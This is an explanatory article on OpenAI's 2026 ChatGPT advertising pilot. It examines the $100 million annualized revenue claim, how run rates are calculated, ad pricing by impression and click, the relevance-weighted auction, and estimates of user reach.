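# ChatGPT ads and the $100 million annualized revenue figure of March 2026

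## What OpenAI announced about ChatGPT ads in March 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and for three years earned money from it mainly by selling subscriptions. On February 9, 2026, the company began showing ads to some US users of ChatGPT's free version and its cheapest paid plan, Go. On March 26, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that this test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launch. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to twelve months, so the figure is a yearly rate, not the amount OpenAI had collected.

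An OpenAI spokesperson said more than 600 advertisers had joined the pilot, according to Babu's *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). Nearly 80% of small and medium-sized businesses had signalled interest, though it is unclear which businesses OpenAI had counted. The company planned to let advertisers buy ads through an online tool in April, without going through a salesperson, and to extend the test in the following weeks to more countries, including Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI also said that ads had not damaged users' trust. Earlier that week, it had put David Dugan, a former advertising executive at Meta, in charge of its global advertising team.

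Nearly all of this rests on OpenAI's word. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), updated the same day, included the claim about trust and the three new countries, but not the revenue figure or the number of advertisers. Those two numbers came only from the spokesperson, whom Reuters did not name. OpenAI was also a private company, so outsiders had no quarterly accounts to check. In January, Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) still described its stock-market listing as "potential". The market research firm eMarketer's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* said that OpenAI "claimed" the $100 million. Some of the surrounding facts have other sources. For example, advertisers in the test told the trade magazine Adweek that the test would run past April, and OpenAI then confirmed it.

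### From "last resort" to launch

In March 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "kind of" hated ads "just as an aesthetic choice", according to Fridman's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He liked that people paid for ChatGPT and that they knew advertisers had not influenced its answers. He thought OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads, but he did not rule them out. He was sure that some kind of ad would suit a chatbot, and when Fridman said he would not want to throw out advertising completely, Altman replied that he only had "a bias against them".

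Altman was harsher at Harvard that spring, where he said that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service and called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling". He also called ads a "last resort for us as a business model", a remark Tangermann quoted in *Sam Altman Is Spiraling*. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates the talk to October 2024, but SmarterX puts it in May, and Harvard Magazine (2024), which covered his visit at the time, gives May 1.

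Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* traces how Altman's tone changed over the following year. In March 2025 he still disliked ads but was willing to take a commission of perhaps 2% when someone bought a product found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for in-depth web research. By the middle of the year he was "not totally against" advertising. In October he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that Instagram had made him think "maybe ads don't always suck", but that OpenAI had no ad model yet.

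Altman had consistently objected to a chatbot recommending products because someone had paid for the recommendation. He raised this worry in the Fridman interview, and he told Stratechery that trust in ChatGPT "would fall precipitously" if it ever gave less than its best answer. But he dropped his belief that subscriptions would be enough, explaining in January 2026 that many people want to use a lot of AI and "don't want to pay" (quoted in Mathrubhumi). The Harvard objection is harder to reconcile with what followed, because it concerned the incentives of any company that depends on ads, however clearly it labels them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), compared his 2024 remarks with the new policy and linked the change to internal forecasts of heavy losses.

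On December 2, 2025, Altman declared a "code red", told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and postponed advertising and other projects, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Google's latest Gemini model had just overtaken OpenAI's on industry tests. About six weeks later, on January 16, 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, who ran its consumer products, announced that ad tests would begin "in the coming weeks". Two days earlier, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026).

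Simo's announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), set out five principles:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising only in support of its mission and to make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells the user, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
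- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be some way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

In the same announcement, OpenAI launched the Go plan in the United States at $8 a month and said the plan would carry ads. OpenAI had first offered Go in India and had expanded it to 171 countries since August 2025.

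### Which launch the six weeks count from

The Reuters story did not give the launch date from which the "six weeks" were counted. It mentioned only that OpenAI had said in January that ads were coming, which may be why DDIY's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $100M Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026) dated the launch to January. Simo's announcement had said "We're not launching ads yet", and the test began on Monday, February 9, according to OpenAI's launch post that day. Business Recorder's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported it on February 10.

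The ads test began on February 9, 45 days (six weeks and three days) before March 26. If the spokesperson meant exactly six weeks, the test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue by March 23. The announcement on January 16 came 69 days, or almost ten weeks, before March 26. Mistakenly counting the six weeks from that announcement makes the business seem to have grown faster, because the period would have ended on February 27, when ads had been running for only 18 days.

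The rollout was gradual from the February date onward. OpenAI said on X that day that the ads were for "a subset" of Free and Go users, as quoted in The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI begins ad testing in the US* (2026). So for part of the six weeks, many people on those two plans could not yet have seen an ad.

### What a user sees, and who sees no ads

OpenAI illustrated its launch post with a sample conversation in which ChatGPT gives tips to someone planning a potluck. Below the answer, a separate box labelled as sponsored advertises an enchilada kit from a shop called Heirloom Groceries, with its price and cooking time. OpenAI repeats in a note that ads do not influence answers and that chats remain private. It chooses ads partly by matching them to the topic of the conversation.

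According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, a menu on the box lets the user hide the ad, report it or find out why it appeared. There is also an "Ask ChatGPT" button that passes the ad into the conversation, because ChatGPT cannot normally see the ads on the user's screen. If the user typed "is that kit any good?" without pressing the button, ChatGPT would have no record of the ad.

The January announcement had shown a more ambitious format, an ad with a button that opened a chat with the advertiser. The example ad, for a holiday-cottage business named Pueblo & Pine, appeared beneath an answer about Santa Fe, New Mexico. The programmer Simon Willison remarked that the advertiser can presumably influence the answers in that chat as much as it likes. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, had named influence on ChatGPT's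 output as his biggest concern about ads. The promise of answer independence covers ChatGPT's own replies but not conversations with an advertiser's bot, even inside the same app.

Many ChatGPT users and conversations get no ads. The plans above Go don't have them: Plus at $20 a month, Pro at $200, and Business, Enterprise and Education. OpenAI also doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18. It bases this prediction on signs such as the age of the account, the times of day it is used and the general topics discussed. The predictions can be wrong, so some adults will see no ads and some teenagers will probably see them.

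The remaining exclusion applies to conversations. Ads may not appear near sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics". A user who asks about a rash should see no ad in that chat, but may see one later in a chat about luggage. By October 2026 OpenAI was accepting some health and financial services advertisers that met its criteria, but no political advertising. It still kept all ads away from personal health conversations. The NYU Stern Center doubted that the exclusion would work, asking how a system like ChatGPT can tell which of the billions of personal questions it receives are sensitive.

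Users on the free plan can also turn off ads in the settings, but they then get fewer daily messages and, according to the help page, lose some tools, such as image generation and Deep Research. Turning off personalization is a separate setting that leaves the ads in place but stops OpenAI from using other chats to choose them. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, do not have the option to turn off ads. To avoid them, they must upgrade to Plus or return to the free plan and turn ads off there.

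### How advertisers buy the ads

Ads are usually priced by CPM, or cost per mille (Latin for thousand), which is what an advertiser pays for a thousand impressions. An impression is one display of one ad to one user, so a person who sees an ad five times accounts for five impressions. Before the launch, OpenAI was asking for a CPM of $60, according to a report in The Information relayed by Tubefilter, which works out to six cents per impression, whether or not the user notices the ad.

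The other common price is cost per click (CPC), which the advertiser pays only when a user clicks. If an advertiser buys a thousand impressions for $60 and five people click, it has in effect paid $12 a click. If only two people click, it has paid $30 a click. An advertiser that buys by the impression therefore bears the risk that few people will click. Buying by the click moves that risk to the seller, here OpenAI, which earns nothing when it shows an ad and nobody clicks.

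Axios reported in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) that advertisers in the early test could buy only by the impression and had to spend at least $50,000. That minimum, a serious commitment for a small business trying out a new medium, buys about 833,000 impressions at a $60 CPM. In March OpenAI was also asking advertisers for insertion orders, which are contracts that commit a buyer to a campaign's dates, terms and spending.

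Self-serve buying removes most of that. Advertisers open an account, set up a campaign in an online tool and pay, without a salesperson or a negotiated contract. OpenAI had promised this for April and missed by a few days. Its head of monetization, Asad Awan, told reporters on May 4 that a trial version of the tool, called Ads Manager, was starting to reach advertisers in the United States. At the same time, the company dropped the $50,000 minimum and began letting advertisers pay per click. These changes could not have contributed to the March figure, which came entirely from the period when OpenAI sold ads only by impression and required high minimums.

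### The first tests abroad

The foreign tests began roughly on schedule. OpenAI's release notes of April 16 listed Canada, Australia and New Zealand as countries where ads were reaching Free and Go users, according to TechWyse's *ChatGPT Ads Go Live in Canada, Australia, and New Zealand* (2026). Several advertising agencies and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the trade magazine AdNews that the Australian test would start on April 17, as Gray reported in *ChatGPT ads start in Australia today* (2026).

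On May 7, OpenAI named the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea as the next markets for ChatGPT ads. The product differed between countries. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that month that American advertisers could already reach people who used ChatGPT without logging in, a group the February launch had left out. OpenAI announced on August 11 that ads had started in all five new countries. On August 31, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annualized revenue of the whole ad business at $1 billion.

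## What "annualized revenue" means

An annualized revenue figure depends on the window, the recent period whose sales a company scales up. If the window is *d* days long, the formula is:

annualized revenue = revenue in the window × 365 ÷ *d*

A shop that takes in $7,000 in a week has annualized revenue of $365,000, even if it opened that week and closes the next.

A run rate of $100 million a year equals about $274,000 in sales a day, $1.9 million a week, or $8.3 million a month. To announce that figure in March, OpenAI needed about $8.3 million in ad sales if it annualized a month of sales, but only about $274,000 if it annualized a single day.

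OpenAI has not said what period of revenue it used. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies typically use a quarter, a month or even one day, and that OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the run rate for the whole company. Two accounts of its method differ, and neither mentions ads. In early 2026 The Information cited a person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's finances, who said the company multiplies its revenue for a recent four-week period by 13. In December, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) said that OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions in a month or quarter with a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products.

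Annualizing from a calendar month rather than four weeks makes a small difference. Twelve Februaries total 336 days, so multiplying February's revenue by 12 understates a company's annual pace by about 8%. Thirteen four-week periods total 364 days, almost a full year. Using one day instead of four weeks can change the result greatly, as happened later with OpenAI's Cyber Monday figure.

### How much OpenAI had earned by March 26

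The test had been running for 45 days when OpenAI announced the figure. At $274,000 a day, it would have earned about $12.3 million in that time. That estimate is probably too high because it requires ads to have sold at that rate from the first day, when only some Free and Go users could see them. If daily sales instead grew steadily from zero to $274,000 on March 26, the total was about $6.2 million.

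A four-week window gives a figure in between. OpenAI would have needed $7.7 million from the last 28 days. With the same steady growth, it would have earned another $1.3 million in the 17 days before that, for a total of about $9 million. By March 26 it would have been selling almost $400,000 of ads a day, so a one-day window would have let it announce $146 million instead of $100 million from the same sales.

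These are estimates, because OpenAI never published the sum. It could have been lower than $6 million if sales were tiny for a month and then jumped, or higher than $12 million if they peaked early and then fell. But no plausible pattern of sales would bring it close to $100 million.

Some coverage gave the impression that OpenAI had earned $100 million in six weeks. Campaign Asia's headline, "OpenAI's ChatGPT Ads trial surpasses $100 million in six weeks", left out the word "annualised", which appears in the article's first sentence. Axios wrote in May that OpenAI had reportedly "banked" over $100 million after six weeks. If OpenAI had earned $100 million in 42 days, its annualized revenue would have been about $870 million. The $1 billion run rate it announced at the end of August would then have been an increase of only 15% since March, instead of the actual tenfold increase.

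### Why ad revenue is not "recurring"

Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) called the March figure "annual recurring revenue", which is a different measure that software companies use for subscriptions. It is the yearly value of the subscriptions customers hold on a given date, excluding one-time sales. If a million people subscribe to Go at $8 a month, the plan has $96 million in annual recurring revenue. Some subscribers will cancel, but the rest will keep paying by default.

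An ad campaign stops when its budget runs out or its end date arrives, unless the advertiser decides to spend more. Suppose a company spends $50,000 over four weeks to try ChatGPT ads and never returns. Those four weeks add $650,000 to OpenAI's annualized revenue, though OpenAI receives only $50,000 from the company.

Many of ChatGPT's advertisers were still experimenting in this way months after the launch. The trade publication AdExchanger spoke to several of them for *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). Lifesight, an early ChatGPT advertiser that measures the effects of advertising, needs about six months of data to work out how ads in one place affect sales elsewhere. Until then, Lifesight's Rajeev Nair said, "dollars will remain in 'test' budgets". Emil Dewy of the agency M+C Saatchi Performance expected advertisers to keep treating the channel as "experimental/optional" until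 OpenAI let them optimize for more goals.

Ad spending can become steady. A retailer may keep buying profitable ads for years, while an unhappy subscriber can leave within a month. But it takes time to see whether advertisers keep buying, and in March OpenAI had only six weeks of evidence.

The abbreviation ARR adds to the confusion because people use it for both annual recurring revenue and annualized run rate. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that revenue had grown from "$2B ARR in 2023" to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. She did not define ARR. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* defined it as "annualized run rate", but also reported that OpenAI's revenue "topped $20 billion in 2025", as though that were the year's total.

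The Information put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, but OpenAI almost certainly earned less than that during the year. If the annualized figure had risen in a straight line from $6 billion to $21.4 billion over the year, OpenAI would have earned about $13.7 billion, because for most of the year it was earning at a much lower rate than in December.

OpenAI has at times used a measure closer to true recurring revenue. When it reported $10 billion in "annual recurring revenue" in 2025, a spokesperson said the figure excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World. But the figure still included revenue from OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own software, and much of that revenue depends on how heavily they use it.

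### Recognized revenue, commitments and forecasts

Recognized revenue is the amount a company records in its accounts for a finished period under accounting rules. A company that sells ads generally records revenue as it delivers what the advertiser bought, such as impressions or clicks. The cash may arrive earlier, if the advertiser pays in advance, or weeks later, if OpenAI sends an invoice. A run rate can start from recognized revenue, but the accounts don't include the figure scaled up to a year.

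An advertiser's promise to spend, such as an insertion order, becomes revenue only as OpenAI shows the ads. If all 600 advertisers in the March test had committed the $50,000 minimum, their commitments would have totaled $30 million, more than double the $12.3 million that OpenAI would have earned in 45 days at a rate of $100 million a year.

OpenAI also gave many advertisers credits to spend on ChatGPT ads. If it had counted the ads bought with those credits as sales at their normal price, it could have raised its run rate by giving ads away. OpenAI told AdExchanger that it had left credits out of the $1 billion figure in August, but that statement did not cover the March figure.

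A forecast differs from a run rate because it includes growth that has not happened yet. According to Axios, OpenAI told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The $2.5 billion is a total for the calendar year, so reaching a $2.5 billion run rate in December would not be enough. Revenue from February onward would have to add up to $2.5 billion, including the early weeks when OpenAI was selling perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars of ads a day.

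The same gap appears in the figures for the whole company. OpenAI has projected about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI began the year at $21.4 billion.

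### Cyber Monday and the $3 billion run rate

At an Axios event in early December 2026, Friar said that ChatGPT's ad business had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. The higher figure came from Cyber Monday (November 30), a major online shopping day. Friar said that it was based on a single, exceptional day's sales and that it was too early to know whether the pace would last, according to iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026).

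A run rate of $3 billion means OpenAI sold about $8.2 million of ads that day. At $2 billion, it had been selling about $5.5 million a day. Cyber Monday therefore brought in roughly $2.7 million more than an ordinary day, which is a good result for a business less than ten months old. Annualizing multiplies that extra $2.7 million by 365, which adds about $1 billion to the run rate. But if every other day of the year stayed at the old pace, the year's revenue would rise only from $2 billion to $2.003 billion.

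The same Monday would have had much less effect under the method The Information described, which multiplies four weeks of sales by 13. Twenty-seven days at $5.5 million and one at $8.2 million give a run rate of about $2.03 billion. The real four-week figure was probably higher, since Black Friday and the days around it are also busy, but reaching $3 billion would have required sales at Cyber Monday's level every day for four weeks.

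In September, before the holiday figures came out, AdExchanger had used the similar example of an ice cream brand that projects its yearly sales from July alone. Advertising also has a peak season, because brands spend heavily in the weeks before Christmas and compete for the same space. Neither EconoTimes nor iProUP gives the period behind Friar's $2 billion figure, so the rise from $2 billion to $3 billion may compare several ordinary weeks with Cyber Monday alone.

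An outside estimate from AdClarity, an ad-tracking service, put spending on ChatGPT ads at $70.7 million in October, iProUP reported. Scaled from 31 days to a full year, that is $832 million, which is less than OpenAI's own figure for August and less than half of the $2 billion Friar gave for the period before the holidays. The estimate may miss a lot of spending, and iProUP cautioned that it does not represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue. Sales may also have risen quickly in November. The estimate is weak evidence against Friar's figure, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider explain the difference.

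### $70 billion or $50 billion

Even with a fixed window, run rates can differ depending on what counts as revenue. In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's company-wide annualized revenue was $70 billion. On October 8, Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The difference came from how sales through partners were counted, not from lost customers.

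Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet, and the provider keeps part of the payment. Mills explained the accounting with help from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $20, both companies are left with $80, but Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and OpenAI reports $80.

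Accountants call these gross and net revenue, and both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules. According to McKenna, the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis.

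So the $70 billion figure was legitimate for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but misleading beside OpenAI's other figures. The Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November and had been flat. Comparing that with September's $70 billion would wrongly suggest that OpenAI had lost more than a quarter of its business in two months.

OpenAI sells some ads through agencies and technology partners. If a partner keeps part of what the advertiser pays, OpenAI has to decide whether to include that part in its revenue (gross) or leave it out (net). When OpenAI announced the $1 billion run rate in August, it did not say whether the figure was gross or net, or what period it had annualized.

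### The case for and against the measure

The best argument for annualized revenue is that it is timely. On March 26 the ad business was six and a half weeks old, and investors could have learned very little about how large it was becoming from its revenue to date, perhaps $6 million to $12 million. AdExchanger considers the measure misleading for seasonal businesses but useful for young ones that are growing consistently, and it put ChatGPT's ads in the second group.

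The March figure was much too low as a prediction of ad revenue over the following twelve months. If the run rate rose steadily from $100 million on March 26 to $1 billion on August 31, OpenAI earned about $240 million from ads in those five months alone. Even if most of the growth came late, the total was probably well over $100 million.

A run rate can also show a slowdown before the year ends. The Journal reported during 2026 that OpenAI's total run rate had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, some 20% below the company's internal target. Annual revenue would have hidden the slowdown, since the 2026 total will be far above the 2025 total whatever happens in December.

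Critics mostly object to how companies use the measure. In 2025 the newsletter Where's Your Ed At argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately reported or leaked annualized figures, so that a regular reader of the business press could easily think OpenAI had made, or would make, more than $10 billion that year. Landymore wrote that investors wanted a clearer picture of OpenAI's finances than annualized revenue gave. Mills thought the measure suited early-stage startups much better than public companies, whose investors prefer actual revenue.

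The charge of deliberate confusion is hard to prove, and it fits the ad figures poorly because OpenAI's spokesperson said "annualized" in March and Friar explained in December that she was extrapolating from one day. The bigger problem is that OpenAI chooses which period to extrapolate from and when to announce the result. It can announce a run rate when the business passes a round number, and it has no duty to announce anything if sales then fall. A figure chosen this way will tend to reflect a high point in sales, which matters little when sales are rising every week but a good deal when they are seasonal.

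OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by publishing the period it measured and the revenue it earned in that period. According to Forlini, OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027. It would then have to report its revenue every quarter, though not necessarily its ad revenue separately.

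## How many people saw ads, and what advertisers paid

The revenue that ads bring in on a given day is the product of four numbers:

daily revenue = eligible users × share of them who see an ad that day × ads per person reached × price per ad

Suppose a service has 10 million eligible users and 20% of them see ads today. If each sees two ads and advertisers pay six cents per ad, the service earns $240,000. Doubling any one of these four numbers doubles the revenue, so it's impossible to tell from the total alone which of them has grown.

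OpenAI's spokesperson gave percentages in March but no count of users, so outsiders can't calculate how many people saw ads. The number of ads shown is easier to estimate. A run rate of $100 million is about $274,000 a day. At the launch price of $60 per thousand impressions, that buys about 4.6 million impressions a day. At $25, which some advertisers were paying by mid-April, it buys about 11 million.

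### Eligible users, daily reach and ad load

An eligible user is someone whose account is allowed to show ads, whether or not one appears. Daily reach is the share of a group that sees at least one ad on a given day. Ad load is how many ads a user sees for a given amount of use.

For example, one eligible user might ask ten questions about renovating a kitchen on Tuesday and see four ads, while another works on a poem and sees none. Daily reach for the pair would be 50%, and the first user's ad load would be four ads per ten answers. If the first user saw eight ads in ten answers on Wednesday, ad load and revenue would both double, but eligibility and reach would stay the same.

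The test began with only some of the eligible users. OpenAI planned to add the rest over the next several weeks, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. On March 21, OpenAI was still saying that ads would reach all US users of the Free and Go plans "in the coming weeks", according to Claw Times, which cited Reuters. So when OpenAI announced the $100 million figure five days later, some eligible users may have had no chance of seeing an ad.

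Around February 20, the search intelligence firm Adthena ran more than 500 ChatGPT prompts and found ads in roughly 0.8% of the responses, or about four responses. At that rate, someone who asks ten questions a day has about an 8% chance of seeing at least one ad that day. For 20% of such people to see one, ads would have to appear in about 2.2% of responses. PPC Land (2026) attributed the low rate to deliberate restraint by OpenAI, but a shortage of advertisers whose products fitted the prompts would have had the same effect.

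### The 85% and the 20%

Alongside the revenue figure, the spokesperson said that almost 85% of Free and Go users were eligible to see ads and that fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. The rest, who were ineligible, presumably included people under 18 and free users who had turned ads off.

Reports differ on which users the 20% is a share of. Campaign Asia described it as a share of eligible US users on the two plans, while PPC Land gave both percentages as shares of ChatGPT users in general. PPC Land's description can't be literally right, because the test covered only the United States and the more expensive plans had no ads, but it suggests that both percentages refer to all Free and Go users.

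Campaign Asia's version means that fewer than 17 of every 100 Free and Go users saw an ad on a given day (20% of the 85 who were eligible). PPC Land's version means fewer than 20 did, or about 24% of eligible users. The definition of a "user" matters more than this small difference, and neither report makes clear whether it means someone who opened ChatGPT that day, that week or that month. If OpenAI counted everyone who had used ChatGPT in the past month, many of the people who saw no ad were not using it that day.

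"Fewer than 20%" is also only an upper limit. At a $60 CPM, OpenAI was selling about 4.6 million impressions a day, which could reach at most 4.6 million people. That would be 20% of eligible users if the United States had 23 million of them, but less than 8% if it had 60 million. Daily reach could be higher if ads sold for less or advertisers bought them with free credits, and would be lower if some people saw several ads.

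Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage, put reach lower still, at about 5% of ChatGPT's mobile users by mid-March, according to CNBC figures that Claw Times relayed. That figure covers everyone reached since the launch, so daily reach in the same group could not have been higher. Reach may have risen quickly afterwards, since Sensor Tower also found that the number of ads grew by about 600%, or sevenfold, in the first half of March. But the 5% estimate leaves out people using ChatGPT on computers, and it may show US reach as a share of mobile users worldwide.

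### From $60 a thousand to bids per click

Gehan and Perloff, in *OpenAI Seeks Premium Prices in Early Ads Push*, reported that OpenAI's launch prices rivaled those for NFL broadcasts and were well above Meta's. Advertisers would not get detailed data on which answers their ads appeared beside or whether the ads led to purchases. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launches ChatGPT ads at premium TV prices* suggested that OpenAI charged per impression because chatbot users rarely click on outside links.

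OpenAI had already lowered its minimum spend to $50,000 before it dropped the minimum in May. PPC Land put the launch minimum at $200,000, Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’* put it at $250,000, and CNBC, as relayed by Claw Times, gave a range of $200,000 to $250,000. At a $60 CPM, $200,000 buys about 3.3 million impressions.

In mid-April, nine weeks after the launch, Digiday reported much lower prices. Jai Amin of the ad agency Jellyfish said the base rate was still $60 but he was seeing averages closer to $45. Another executive had recently paid between $25 and $35 when buying through Criteo, an advertising technology company that sells ChatGPT ads. Ad Age had reported prices as low as $15.

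In June, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) described this as a drop from $60 to $25 in ten weeks. That exaggerates the fall, because it compares OpenAI's launch rate with the bottom of one buyer's range. The drop from $60 to Amin's $45 is 25%, compared with 58% for the drop to $25. Prices had clearly weakened, but even $25 was well above the average CPMs Digiday cited for Facebook ($4.82) and Instagram ($7.63), though below LinkedIn's $39.19.

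The Information reported on April 15 that advertisers could bid $3 to $5 per click, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* (2026), which mentioned screenshots of the new ad-buying tool. When OpenAI made the option public in May, it argued in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad was relevant, because people often use ChatGPT to make decisions.

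Multiplying the price per click by the number of clicks per thousand impressions gives a figure comparable to a CPM. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S*, reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT ads in the United States led to a click. If the rate is 0.9%, a thousand impressions produce nine clicks, which bring OpenAI $27 to $45 at $3 to $5 a click. That is close to the range of CPMs most of Digiday's sources quoted in April. To match the original $60 CPM, OpenAI would have to earn $6.67 a click.

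OpenAI then added a way to buy ads aimed at conversions, which are actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases or sign-ups. In late May, it told advertisers that those who had set up conversion tracking by June 1 would get early access by June 5 (PPC Land, 2026). The advertiser chooses one kind of conversion and can set a maximum bid per conversion. OpenAI's system estimates how likely a conversion is and sets a bid for each auction.

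Advertisers still pay for clicks or impressions, not conversions. For example, if a shop sets a cap of $50 a sale and the system expects 4% of clicks to lead to a sale, a click is worth up to $2 to the shop (4% of $50). If the shop pays $2 a click but only 2% of clicks lead to a sale, each sale costs $100. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* states that the cap is not a guaranteed cost.

On that help page, OpenAI also recommends paying by the impression and warns that choosing clicks "will lower your conversions". It reasons that some people see an ad, don't click, and buy later. But an advertiser that follows this advice pays whether or not anyone clicks, as every advertiser did in March.

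In August, OpenAI said that most campaigns were priced by the click or aimed at a result such as a sale. A few large advertisers paying by the impression could still account for much of the revenue, because OpenAI was counting campaigns rather than the money spent on them.

### How the auction sets a price

ChatGPT ads were not sold through a live auction in mid-April. PPC Land linked the early range of prices partly to negotiated minimums. The marketing site The Keyword reported that by June the ads were sold by auction and $60 had become the default maximum bid per thousand impressions.

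OpenAI describes its system as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Relevance-weighted means that the winner depends on how well the ad fits the conversation as well as on the bid. Second-price means that the winner pays only enough to beat the runner-up, which may be less than it bid. OpenAI does not publish the exact formula, but the usual method is to multiply each bid by a relevance score. The bids and scores in this illustration are invented:

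| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | 0.9 | 2.70 |
| B | $5.00 | 0.5 | 2.50 |

Advertiser A wins despite bidding $2 less than B. It pays only enough to beat B's score of 2.50, which at a relevance of 0.9 is about $2.78 a click (2.50 ÷ 0.9) instead of the $3 it bid. If A's ad were a slightly worse match, with a relevance of 0.8, its score would be 2.40, and B would win and pay $4.80 a click (2.40 ÷ 0.5).

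Choosing the lower bid can also earn OpenAI more. Suppose relevance reflects how often people click, so A gets nine clicks per thousand impressions and B gets five. A's nine clicks at $2.78 each bring in about $25. In an ordinary second-price auction, which doesn't weight bids by relevance, B would win and pay A's bid of $3 per click, so its five clicks would bring in $15.

The price also depends on who else is bidding. Suppose B were replaced by an advertiser that bid $1 and had a relevance of 0.6, for a score of 0.60. A would still win with its $3 bid but would pay only 67 cents a click (0.60 ÷ 0.9), unless OpenAI had set a higher minimum price. If OpenAI adds ad space faster than advertisers join, more auctions will have weak competition like this, and prices can fall even if nobody lowers a bid.

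In this auction, partner companies bring advertisers' budgets, and OpenAI's own system decides which ad appears. OpenAI's Asad Awan said in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that the company does not have real-time bidding, a common system on the web in which outside companies bid for each ad space as a page loads.

### What advertisers were paying by autumn 2026

OpenAI does not publish average prices. Its *Frequently asked questions* tells advertisers that the company has no performance benchmarks yet, but recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. Search Engine Journal's *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* warned that people were beginning to treat this range as the normal price. The range is only a suggested ceiling for a first campaign, and since August many new campaigns have used automatic bidding by default.

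The best evidence on actual prices comes from advertisers and agencies that have shared their results. Search Engine Journal collected four such tests:

| Advertiser or agency | Amount spent | Average CPC | Click rate | CPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostinger (web hosting) | Nearly $70,000 | Not given | Not given | Above $65 |
| Common Thread Collective, for an online shop | $9,620 | $4.41 | 0.94% | About $41 (calculated) |
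| Floyd Blaikie, for a campaign aimed at businesses | About 7,000 Canadian dollars | $9.29 | 0.7% | $64.34 |
| Synter | $4,429 | $9.89 | Not given | Not given |

Synter's average covers countries with very different prices. It paid $5.10 a click in the United Kingdom, $10.62 in the United States and $22.89 in New Zealand, where it bought few clicks. The largest account whose prices are public paid $1.72 a click, according to *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026). The highest known price is about 13 times the lowest.

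Two of the four tests had CPMs above the original $60, months after prices were reported to be collapsing. Those advertisers may have been competing for unusually valuable customers, or bidding too high on a new platform. Only four advertisers chose to share their results, out of tens of thousands, so the tests are weak evidence of what most advertisers pay. But they show that $25 is not a safe estimate of the current CPM for ChatGPT ads.

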